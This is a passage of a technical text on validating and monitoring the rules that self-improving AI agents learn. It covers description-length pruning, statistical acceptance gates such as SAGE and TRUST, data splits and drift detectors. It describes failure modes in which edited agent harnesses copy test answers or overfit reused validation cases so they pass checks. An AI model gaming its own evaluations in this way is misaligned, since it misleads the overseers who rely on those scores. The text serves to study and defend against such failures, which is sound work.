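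Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL starts from answers the model already gives, so of the many policies that solve a new task, it tends towards those closest to the original. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time and an equally good one 1% of the time. RL will mostly reinforce the first, whereas SFT moves the model towards whichever answer is in the training data. A model that always gives the first answer has a divergence from the original of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, compared with about 4.6 for one that always gives the second.

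According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the experiments in *RL's Razor* (R² = 0.96). If that held generally, developers could estimate forgetting from the new task's data alone. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across all its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. The paper notes that the evidence in *RL's Razor* came mostly from synthetic tasks. Both papers report that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and *Retaining by Doing* adds that SFT causes less forgetting when it trains on answers produced by RL.

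The divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but developers still need to rerun the old tasks. The measurements also cover only how far training happened to move the model, so they don't establish that an explicit penalty would prevent the same forgetting.

### A price for every clause

For rules written in words, a designer can penalise length. The minimum description length principle chooses the rules that minimise

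bits needed to state the rules + bits needed to describe the cases, given the rules

A bit is one yes-or-no choice. Suppose a rule gets some of 200 cases wrong, and the description must list them as exceptions. Picking out one case among 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Adding a clause that names one of 64 fields in the record and one of 64 values takes 6 + 6 = 12 bits. If the clause corrects one case, the description grows by about 4.4 bits, so the learner leaves the clause out. If it corrects two, the description shrinks by about 3.3 bits, so the learner keeps it.

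The penalty on a clause also accounts for the search that produced it. There are 2¹², or 4,096, clauses of this form, so a search can easily find one that corrects a single case by chance.

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to agents that use software tools. The system collects failed runs and uses a language model to compare each one with a correct run and propose an if-then rule. It keeps the rule only if it improves the agent's performance on the same task. It then translates the rules into a fixed vocabulary, so that differences in wording don't affect their length, and tries deleting each rule or widening it from one tool to a category of tools. It accepts an edit only if the total description gets shorter.

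Their version has a flaw in the second part of the description. For n failures, of which the rules correct k, it charges

−k log(k/n) − (n − k) log(1 − k/n)

This is the number of bits needed to record which failures the rules corrected. It can be as small when they correct few failures as when they correct many. With 100 failures, it is about 47 bits whether the rules correct 90 or 10. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimise it. They rely on starting from a full set of rules that already works well, so that deleting a useful rule increases the number of bits. If the rules corrected fewer than half of the failures, deleting a useful one would make the description shorter.

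The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks. Gao and colleagues tested the last method only on the ordinary tasks.

| Rules in the instructions | ToolHop | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL | BFCL, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 35.1% | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| All proposed rules | 27.6% | 42.1% | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| Shortened by description length | 31.1% | 43.1% | 56.6% | 48.5% |
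| Merged by a language model | 27.5% | – | 52.1% | – |

Shortening reduced the rules from 72 to 67 on ToolHop and from 151 to 121 on BFCL, and accuracy rose in all four columns. The gains from this step were small. On ToolHop's 70 ordinary tasks, 3.5 points is between two and three tasks. On new tools, most of the improvement came from having rules at all. Having a language model merge the rules gave worse results on BFCL than leaving them alone, which fits the earlier evidence that rewriting damages lessons. The method also needs a correct run for every failure, or at least a reliable score, and a shop's support agent often has neither.

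### How many rules to keep

Even a correct rule takes time to check. The PRODIGY planner therefore measured the value of each learned rule with a formula by Minton, which Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give as

utility = average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies − average cost of checking it

A rule that saves 200 milliseconds but applies in only 5% of checks saves 10 milliseconds per check on average. If each check takes 12 milliseconds, the planner is faster without the rule.

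PRODIGY first estimated a rule's value from the problem that had produced it, then measured the rule on later problems and discarded it if it took more time to use than it saved. Zito-Wolf reports that about 20% of the rules survived and that the planner became two to three times faster, close to what hand-written rules achieved. He also points out that weak rules could distort the measurement, because they were credited with some of the savings that better rules would have produced.

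The utility problem is that performance eventually gets worse as a system learns more. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry attribute this to overfitting, because the rules suit the training problems but not necessarily new ones. They measured how much work a small problem solver needed on test problems when it kept every rule it learned. The work was lowest after four training problems in a sentence-parsing task and after three in an artificial task, then rose as the solver learned more. They propose ending learning when performance on separate problems gets worse, which is early stopping applied to a list of rules.

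The comparison with overfitting holds for only part of the problem. Some learned rules made the solver search useless paths on new problems, as an overfitted rule would. But adding rules also increases the work of checking them, even if every rule is right. In one of Chaudhry and Holder's artificial tasks, each goal had only one applicable method, so the learned rules could not lead the solver to a wrong one. The work still rose steadily with each added rule, because the solver had to check rules it didn't need.

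Agents with written memory face a similar choice. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a system at IBM that extracts lessons from an agent's runs, merges near-duplicates into guidelines, and records how many lessons support each guideline. They gave agents different numbers of guidelines on 168 AppWorld tasks.

| DeepSeek-V3.2: guidelines | Tasks solved | gpt-oss-120b: guidelines | Tasks solved |
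|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 0 | 39.9% |
| 12 | 82.7% | 24 | 53.6% |
| 19 | 83.9% | About 29, partly chosen for each task | 55.4% |
| 47 | 85.7% | All 199 | 51.2% |
| All 191 | 89.3% | | |

The stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, kept improving as it received more guidelines, while gpt-oss-120b did best with a small selection of them. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

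The evidence for the weaker model is thin. The paper treats differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, and the gap between 55.4% and 51.2% is seven tasks. It also compares four set-ups on the test tasks, so the best score probably includes some luck. It is safer to say that another 170 guidelines did not help this model. They also raised the tokens it processed per task from 116,000 to 166,000.

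A model's strength also doesn't reliably predict how much it gains from the guidelines. Gemma-4-31B solved 63.4% of its tasks without memory, far more than gpt-oss-120b, but the full set of guidelines added only 1.2 points, compared with 11.3 for gpt-oss-120b.

The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 are also evidence against requiring every rule to be supported by two cases. Of its 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson. Adding them to the other 47 raised the score by six tasks, slightly more than noise. A lesson learned only once may be an accident or describe a rare but real situation, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

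### Cases that were never seen

None of these methods would have corrected the refund agent's rule. The clause "and the shop shipped it" adds 12 bits to the description and corrects none of the 200 past cases, so the shortest description is the wide rule, "if the parcel is late, refund". In a neural policy, an input that marks outside sellers would have been zero in every past case, so no case would have increased its weight, and weight decay would have shrunk it towards zero. A KL penalty would have kept the agent close to how the reference policy handled outside sellers' orders, which helps only if that policy had already learned to handle them correctly.

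The first wrong refund would not change the shortest description either, because listing one exception is still shorter than adding the clause. The designer could give expensive mistakes more weight, so that a single one justifies the clause, but somebody has to know which mistakes are expensive.

Support from many past cases doesn't guarantee that a rule is right either. One of the best-supported guidelines in IBM's system was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without memory. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty, which works whatever the default is.

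## Validation before a changed rule is accepted

The paging guideline that Jayaram and colleagues rewrote by hand looks better than the one it replaced, but the original must have looked sensible too. An acceptance gate tests a changed rule before it replaces the current one. The simplest kind, a greedy gate, runs both rules on the same validation cases and accepts the changed rule if it scores higher. The reliability of that comparison depends on which cases the designer held out and how often the gate has already used them.

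### Choosing cases that match the claim

Designers can hold out cases in several ways, and each supports a different claim.

| What the designer holds out | Claim that the test supports |
|---|---|
| Cases picked at random | The rule works on more cases like those in the record |
| All cases from certain sources, such as some of the sellers | The rule works for sellers it has not met |
| The most recent cases | A rule learned from the past works on what comes next |
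| One whole environment, such as a building or another shop | The rule works in a new environment of that kind |

No split of the refund agent's first 200 cases into training and test sets would have exposed its faulty rule, because the shop had shipped every parcel itself. Suppose the shop opens to outside sellers and records 40 more complaints, 4 of them about outside sellers' orders. If the agent learns from the first 200 cases and the designer tests it on the 40 new ones, the rule "if the parcel is late, refund" gets those 4 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The error rate in use will be the same as long as outside sellers' orders make up a tenth of the complaints.

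Now suppose the designer picks the 40 test cases at random from all 240, and the agent still learns the wide rule from the rest. On average, the test contains only 0.67 complaints about outside sellers, so the measured error averages 1.7%. In 48% of splits the test contains none, and the rule gets a perfect score. The random split gives a fair estimate of the error over the whole record, but most of that record predates the change.

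A split by time may not show whether a rule works for a new seller. If three outside sellers have joined, the agent may learn a separate rule for each seller's name. The latest complaints involve the same three sellers, so these rules can pass the test and still be useless for a fourth. To test for this, the designer has to hold back every complaint about one seller while the agent learns, then test the rules on those complaints. With three sellers, only three such tests are possible, however many complaints each seller has.

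Closely related cases also need to stay on the same side of the split. If a customer writes three times about one parcel, a random split may put two of the messages in the learning set and the third in the test set. A rule that has only memorised the parcel will then handle the third message correctly.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, report results for familiar and new environments separately. Their agent, a language model with 27 billion weights, carries out household tasks in ALFWorld and edits its own weights between periods of work. After one edit, its success rate rose from 45.8% to 48.4% in rooms that also occur in its practice tasks and from 37.8% to 42.2% in rooms that don't, so the improvement carried over to new rooms. The unedited agent had learned from neither set of rooms and was already eight points worse in the new ones, so the lower success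 rate there is not a sign of overfitting to the practice rooms.

### Answers copied into the rule

Even a careful split between training and test cases cannot show whether a rule works on new cases if the test answers get into the rule some other way. For example, a memory entry that reads "order 4417: refund" gives the right answer for order 4417 whenever a test includes that order.

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, skills, tools and program code around the language model. To find out where a failed attempt went wrong, the system gives the agent the correct answer, asks for a proper solution, and compares the two attempts. It then tests the edited harness partly on the same batch of 40 tasks. The risk of accepting an edit that simply contains the answers is therefore high, because such an edit would do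 very well on the test.

A separate language model therefore inspects each edited file before this test. It scores the file from 0 to 1 on whether the file contains failed questions together with their answers, and rejects the edit if the score is above 0.8. It also rejects any edit that adds more than five worked examples. The system can revise a rejected edit up to three times.

On questions about telecom networks, the final agent scored 86.9% with these checks and 80.1% without them. Jiang and colleagues removed both checks together, so overlong prompts may account for as much of the difference as copied answers. The result also comes from a single model and dataset. The inspection checks only for direct copying, so a lesson that contains no answer but applies to only one question could still pass.

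### Reusing the same validation cases

A system can also fit its validation cases without seeing the answers. The gate accepts changes that suit those particular cases, and later changes build on them.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a deliberate stress test in which the same 20 questions were used both to suggest changes to an agent and to test them. The agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposed a change to the agent's memory or its choice of articles, and a greedy gate accepted or rejected it. Averaged over five runs, the score on the 20 questions rose by 24.4 points. On 100 separate test questions, the score was 5.1 points above its starting level after the first round but 2.2 points below it after the tenth. The small final loss could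 be noise, but the gap of more than 26 points between the two score changes is far too large for that.

How fast this happens depends partly on how much each test reveals. With 200 validation cases, an accept-or-reject verdict gives at most one bit of information. An overall accuracy has 201 possible values, so it gives just under 8 bits at most, and a list of failed cases can give up to 200. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves prompts for another model. The agent can read full records of the training attempts, but its validation tool returns only the overall accuracy. Its final choice doesn't have to be the prompt with the highest validation score, and Li and colleagues found that on small datasets this choice could do better on the test than the top-scoring prompt.

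In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a more formal method, the reusable holdout. A program stands between the analyst and the held-out cases and answers each request for a score as follows:

1. It calculates the score on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out cases.
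3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With the reusable holdout, an analyst can ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In one experiment, the features had no relation to the labels, so no rule could be right more than half the time. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set to help choose features measured an accuracy of more than 60% on that set. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. But the noise it adds has to be large enough to hide the influence of any single case. In a set of 20, each case changes the accuracy by five percentage points, so the noise would also hide most real improvements.

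There is good evidence that reusing a test set can be harmless. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to the old test images, later classifiers should have improved less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

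Small agent tests differ from ImageNet mainly in size. With the 50,000 images in the old ImageNet test, the earlier bound for a finite set of rules limits the gap to 1.3 points for a million classifiers, provided they were fixed in advance. The same formula gives 39 points for ten rules and 20 cases. The stress test was also unusual because the model proposing the changes worked from the same 20 cases that the gate used.

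Self-improving systems often reuse cases in less obvious ways. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the tasks into two sets and lets the agent study its failures on only one of them. An edit is accepted if the success rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither. The second set therefore helps to select every edit, although the agent never reads its records. With one model, MiniMax M2.5, success on the second set of command-line tasks rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. This is a validation result, so success on entirely new tasks would probably be somewhat lower.

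### Counting repaired and broken cases

The greedy gate can accept a change on little evidence, as one of its mistakes in the main experiments by Gao and colleagues shows. The proposed change required an agent that was writing programs to check that its program passed the first example in the problem statement before it stopped. The gate accepted the change because the average score on 40 validation problems rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, but on 300 test problems the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one test problem, the first example needed only half of the calculation, and the new program left out the other half.

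The four-point rise came from four problems that scored better and two that scored worse. The other 34 scored the same. If the change had made no difference, each of the six would have been equally likely to improve or worsen, and four or more would have improved 34% of the time.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a gate around this kind of count. It runs the current and the changed rule on the same cases and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. Let w be the number of newly solved cases, b the number of broken ones, and m = w + b. The gate calculates

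p = P[X ≥ w], where X is the number of successes in m trials that each succeed with probability q

With q = ½, this is the chance that a fair coin would favour the change at least as strongly. Five newly solved cases against three broken ones give

(56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 0.36

while eight against none give 1/256, or about 0.004. Both numbers come from eight changed cases, but only the second is good evidence. The sign in the formula has to be ≥ and not >. When no case has changed, p must be 1 so that the gate keeps the current rule, as Wang and colleagues intend, whereas a strict inequality would make it 0.

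A designer may regard a broken case as worse than a missed improvement. If one broken case counts as much as λ newly solved ones, the break-even probability becomes q = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 2, q is ⅔, and eight newly solved cases with none broken give p = 0.039. If a change solves w new cases and breaks b, SAGE accepts it only if w is greater than λb, p is below a chosen level, and b is no more than a set fraction of the cases the current rule solves.

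Wang and colleagues attached this gate to SkillOpt, which edits a written skill and normally uses a greedy gate. They tested both versions with four models on five benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4, edits accepted by the greedy gate broke 36.5% of previously solved cases in mathematics and 42.8% in questions about office documents, while edits accepted by the new gate broke none. The new gate also gave a higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Counting newly solved and broken cases, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

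The table of final scores has no row for the original, unedited skill, so it does not show whether the accepted edits improved that skill. A gate that rejected every edit would also break nothing, and part of the 8.7 points may come from avoiding damage that SkillOpt would otherwise have done. Some of the broken cases may also be noise, since an agent that solves a hard problem once may fail it on a second attempt with the same skill.

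The significance test also covers only one comparison at a time, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a system proposes 30 worthless changes and the gate tests each at the 5% level, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, even if each test uses fresh cases.

### An error budget for a series of changes

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, aims to limit, over a whole series of changes, the expected share of accepted changes that make the rule worse by at least a tolerance ε. In the main experiments, ε was 10 percentage points and the limit, q, was 30%. The gate treats q as an allowance that it uses up over the rounds.

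TRUST measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that the gate calculates from the data. Its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the change is harmful, meaning worse by at least ε. The e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. This holds whenever the gambler stops, so the gate can check the evidence after every case and accept the change as soon as there is enough.

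In each round, TRUST follows these steps:

1. A language model reads the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds, then decides what fraction of the remaining budget to spend. By default, every round gets an equal share.
2. The gate sets a testing level α equal to that amount multiplied by (number of changes accepted so far + 1), up to a fixed maximum. It deducts the amount from the budget whether or not it accepts the change.
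3. It draws validation cases at random, up to 40 from a pool of 200, and runs both rules on each.
4. After each case, it updates the e-value M, which starts at 1.
5. It accepts the change as soon as M reaches 1/α. If that hasn't happened by the last case, the current rule stays.

The update in step 4 is

new M = M × [1 + η(Y − u)/u]

Y is 1 if only the changed rule solves the case, ½ if the two rules do equally well, and 0 if only the current rule solves it. The number u is the highest average Y that a harmful change could have, which is 0.45 when the tolerance is 10 points. The gambler stakes a fraction η of the money on each case.

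In the first of 30 rounds, the default share of the budget is 0.3/30 = 0.01, so M has to reach 100. With η = ½, a newly solved case multiplies M by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a broken case by 0.5. Six newly solved cases and 34 ties take M to about 110, which is enough, while five and 35 take it only to 72. With one broken case, the change needs eight newly solved ones. Ties count slightly in favour of a change because they are evidence that it is not ten points worse. (The experiments averaged four values of η.)

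Once the gate has accepted three changes, the same share of the budget gives α = 0.04, and M has to reach only 25. A gate that limits the share of bad acceptances can afford to take more chances as the number of good ones grows. The guarantee itself follows in three steps:

- If the gate accepts a harmful change in some round, the final number of accepted changes is at least the number accepted before that round plus one. The harmful change therefore adds at most 1/(number accepted before + 1) to the final share.
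- The gate accepts a harmful change with probability at most α, so the expected addition is at most α/(number accepted before + 1), which is exactly the amount it deducted from the budget.
- The deductions never add up to more than q, so neither does the expected share.

The language model in step 1 can't break this guarantee, because it chooses how much of the budget to use before the test, and the total can't exceed the budget. If it chooses poorly, it only wastes the budget on bad changes.

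The weak point of this check is that it reuses cases. The pool has 200 cases and each round draws up to 40, so in later rounds the gate has already used most of the cases it draws, and those cases may have influenced the proposed change. TRUST allows for this by adding to u β times the probability that the next case has been used before. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that a harmful change has an average Y of at most 0.45 + β on reused cases.

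Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, which is 2 points on the scale of score differences. This allows for reused cases making a change look at most 2 points better than it is, so a change that is truly 10 points worse would still look at least 8 points worse. In their stress test, the score on the reused questions pulled ahead of the test score by an average of about 2.7 points per round. The bias was probably smaller in the main experiments, which used a larger pool, but Gao and colleagues leave open how to estimate β from data.

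### What strict and lax gates cost

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy gate and two existing statistical gates, PACE and SGM, over 30 rounds. PACE tests each change separately at the 5% level. SGM, which they ran in two versions, limits the chance of accepting even one bad change in the whole series. The table gives averages over six combinations of model and benchmark, with five runs of each. An "improving" change is one that raised the score on the run's 300 separate test cases.

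| Gate | Accepted changes that did not improve the test score | Improving changes accepted | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM, Bernstein version | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

The fall from 45.6% to 2.8% is TRUST's main result. The first column includes accepted changes that left the test score the same, so not every change it counts did harm. PACE did slightly better on this measure but rejected more of the real improvements.

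The final gains of TRUST and the greedy gate differ by only 1.2 points. The greedy gate accepted many useless or harmful changes, but it also accepted about half of the improving ones, which made up for most of the damage. Its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points per run, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. For an agent already in use, this steadiness may matter more than the final score.

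TRUST rejected about six in seven of the changes that would have improved the agent and still had the highest average gain, partly because of the experiment's design. Gao and colleagues gave the agent obvious faults at the start, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title on the page. Repairing a fault like that produces a gain large enough to pass even a strict gate. An agent without such faults improves in smaller steps, and a strict gate would reject most of them.

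The exact test that SAGE uses can reject a real improvement when there are too few validation cases. Suppose a change repairs 5% of cases and breaks none. At the 5% level with λ = 1, the gate requires at least five newly solved cases. With 40 validation cases, the gate would accept the change only about 5% of the time. The greedy gate would accept it 87% of the time, but would also accept 40% of changes that repair 5% of cases and break another 5%. With 200 fresh cases, the exact test would accept the real improvement 97% of the time.

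TRUST's settings involve the same trade-off. In one of the six combinations, it accepted nothing when the tolerance was zero. With a tolerance of 15 points, 58% of the changes it accepted failed to improve the test score, compared with 10% at the usual tolerance of 10 points. The final gain was 11.6 points at both the 10-point and 15-point tolerances.

Some gates are laxer than they appear. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, describe a system that invents practice tasks for an agent and writes a lesson when the agent fails one. It accepts the lesson after the agent has succeeded at the same task three times in a row with the lesson in its instructions. Three successes in a row sound demanding, but the system revises the lesson after each failure and gives up only after the eighth, so there are seven chances to start a successful run. If the agent can solve the task half the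 time and the lessons have no effect, the chance that the system accepts one is

1 − (1 − 0.5³)⁷ ≈ 61%

For a task that the agent solves 30% of the time, it is about 17%. The gate also tests each lesson only on the task that produced it, and agents can fix an old failure without improving on new tasks. Even so, adding all the lessons to the agent's instructions raised its success rate on separate AppWorld tasks from 44.3% to 60.2%. A lax gate may be acceptable for written lessons because a useless one often does little harm beyond lengthening the instructions.

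If there is too little evidence to accept or reject a rule, the validation step can also collect more. COMPOSER, which Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong presented in 1992, did this for control rules in planning. It kept solving sample problems until the average time a candidate rule saved was far enough from zero, given how much the savings varied, to reach a chosen level of confidence. It then added the rule if the average was positive and discarded it if the average was negative. COMPOSER measured the time each candidate saved when used with the rules already accepted. This avoided the fault in PRODIGY's method, which credited weak rules with savings that came from better ones.

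More sensitive measurements help too. The household agent that Fan and colleagues studied wasted many steps because its replies reached the length limit before it had chosen an action. An episode has up to 50 steps but only one final outcome, so the share of wasted steps is a much more precise measure than the share of completed tasks. The agent tuned its edits using the share of wasted steps and checked them against the share of completed tasks. It could then request one confirmation on 256 reserved tasks before deciding whether to keep an edit.

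The agent kept one edit in four nights of such work. On the second night, that edit reduced wasted steps on the reserved tasks by 6.3 points. Another edit had raised the number of completed tasks in the agent's own small tests, but on the fourth night it brought no improvement on the reserved tasks. The agent attributed the earlier gains to overfitting and withdrew the edit.

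## Monitoring a rule in use

Monitoring means continuing to check the rule on the cases it is handling now. An acceptance test built from the refund agent's first 200 cases could not have caught the mistakes the agent made after the shop opened to outside sellers.

### Situations, actions and outcomes

A designer can watch three things, and they differ in how soon they arrive and in which kinds of shift they can reveal.

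| What the designer watches | When it arrives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Situations, such as complaints and order records | At once | Covariate shift, and label shift if it leaves traces in the situations |
| Actions, such as the share of complaints refunded | At once | The same shifts, if they alter what the rule does, and unintended changes to the rule itself |
| Outcomes, such as whether each refund was right | Days to months later | Any shift that changes the error rate, including concept shift |

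A rule's actions are worth monitoring even if the rule is fixed and always acts the same way in the same situation, in which case its actions contain no information that the situations lack. For example, when a rule responds to customers' messages, their wording can change in thousands of ways that don't matter, so it is easier to track the share of refunds, which is a single number.

Outcomes often arrive for only some cases. A seller may dispute a wrong refund at the end of the month, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refused may shop elsewhere. To measure the error rate fairly, the shop needs a person to check a random sample of all decisions. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls missing outcomes a major obstacle to using the early detectors. It adds that situations alone can reveal more than covariate shift if the designer can make some assumptions. For example,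 the frozen tracking pages revealed the new courier's loss rate.

### Comparing new situations with old ones

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of cases differ by more than chance would explain. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on images. The best one overall used the outputs of the classifier that was already in use:

1. Run the classifier on a set of old held-out images and a batch of new ones, and record the probability it gives to each of K labels.
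2. For each label, find the share of old images and the share of new images with a probability of at most z. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between these two shares for any z.
3. Convert each statistic to a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same source.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K. With ten labels and α = 5%, the limit is 0.5%, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

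Rabanser and colleagues altered handwritten digits and small photographs in various ways. On average, the test detected 47% of the shifts using 100 new images and 79% using 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. When only a tenth of the new images were altered, it detected the shift 25% of the time using 100 images and 66% using 10,000. The proportion is the same for the refund agent, where outside sellers account for a tenth of complaints.

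A shift can also be easy to detect and harmless. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new ones. Even the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits differed, apparently because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

Rabanser and colleagues judge the harm by training a second classifier to tell new images from old. People then label the images it most confidently identifies as new, and the designer measures the original classifier's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking every image, but it may overstate the harm because these images are the most unusual.

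*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors classifiers that screen for unsafe content. It runs the monitor on 50 streams without any shift, records the highest Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic in each, and sets the alarm at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This limits false alarms over the whole monitoring period, but only roughly, because the threshold depends on the two or three highest values. The paper also tries a betting test with the same settings for every classifier. At one setting, the test detected all the shifts for encoder models, which are built to read text, but only 57% to 77% for decoder models, which are built to generate it.

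### An adaptive window on the error rate

When outcomes are available, the designer can monitor the error rate directly. An average over the last 50 cases is noisy, while an average over the last 5,000 responds slowly to a change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, which chooses the length of the window from the data:

1. Add the latest outcome to the window, as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct action.
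2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁, and compare their average errors. Do this for many possible splits.
3. If the averages for any split differ by more than ε, report a change and drop the older part.

With n cases in the window and a confidence setting δ, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

For 1,000 older and 1,000 newer cases and δ = 0.05, the threshold ε is 0.11. ADWIN would therefore miss a rise in wrong refunds from 4% to 8%, and would need about 8,800 cases in each group to detect it reliably. The threshold is conservative here because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, while errors at a rate of 4% vary much less.

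*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still describes ADWIN as effective for both sudden and gradual changes. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that when changes are abrupt, the total error of ADWIN's estimates depends on how many changes there are, not on whether they are large enough to detect. A change too small to detect adds little error to the estimate, but even a small rise in wrong refunds can cost the shop a lot of money.

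### The cost of checking every day

If the shop tests for a change every day at the 5% level, and nothing changes, it can expect 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may well start to ignore alarms.

A sequential test allows for repeated checking. Abraham Wald developed the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the share of wrong refunds has risen from 4% to 8%. It starts with a ratio R = 1 and updates it after each refund that a person has checked:

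- A wrong refund multiplies R by 0.08/0.04 = 2.
- A correct refund multiplies R by 0.92/0.96 ≈ 0.958.

The shop raises an alarm when R reaches 20, meaning the evidence favours 8% by 20 to 1. R is an e-value, like those in the acceptance gate, so if the true rate is still 4%, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

If the rate has risen to 8%, the logarithm of R grows on average by

0.08 × ln 2 + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.96) ≈ 0.0163

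per case. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 184 cases on average. The true figure is nearer 200, because the last wrong refund usually takes R past 20. A shop that checks ten refunds a day would therefore need about three weeks, plus any delay in finding out whether each refund was right.

This calculation assumes that the rate had already risen when the test began. During a long period at 4%, R shrinks. After 1,000 such cases it is typically about two millionths, and it would then take roughly 800 cases at 8% to get back to 1. The usual remedy, CUSUM, resets R to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a minimum average number of cases between them. With the alarm set at R = 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 cases apart on average, and detecting the rise takes roughly 400 cases.

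### A test for harmful change

Wald's test requires the shop to name both error rates in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, remove this requirement and ignore any shift that does little harm. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points.
2. From held-out cases, calculate an upper bound U on the rule's error on the old source.
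3. After each new case with a known outcome, calculate a lower bound L on the average error since monitoring began. L must hold at all times at once, with a small total chance of ever failing.
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if U is too low or L is ever too high. If each of these has a probability of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof allows any kind of shift, but it requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum.

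Podkopaev and Ramdas ran the test on a digit classifier with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find it the easiest to cope with. The test correctly raised no alarm for distortions the classifier could handle.

The main drawback is that L refers to the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and the error is 4% for 1,000 cases, then rises to 8%. The average doesn't pass 6% until after another 1,000 cases, so even perfect knowledge of the outcomes wouldn't give an earlier alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a variant that starts a new test at every case and reports the first alarm from any of them. This avoids the long average but, like CUSUM, controls only how often false alarms occur.

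### Faster alarms and fewer labels

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that also suggests a likely cause of any change. It gives each new case a p-value, which is the share of reference cases where the model's prediction was at least as far from the true outcome as it was for the new case. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program bets against this even spread, so it wins money when the p-values cluster. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that a single odd case is weak evidence of a change, but a long run of small p-values makes the winnings grow steadily.

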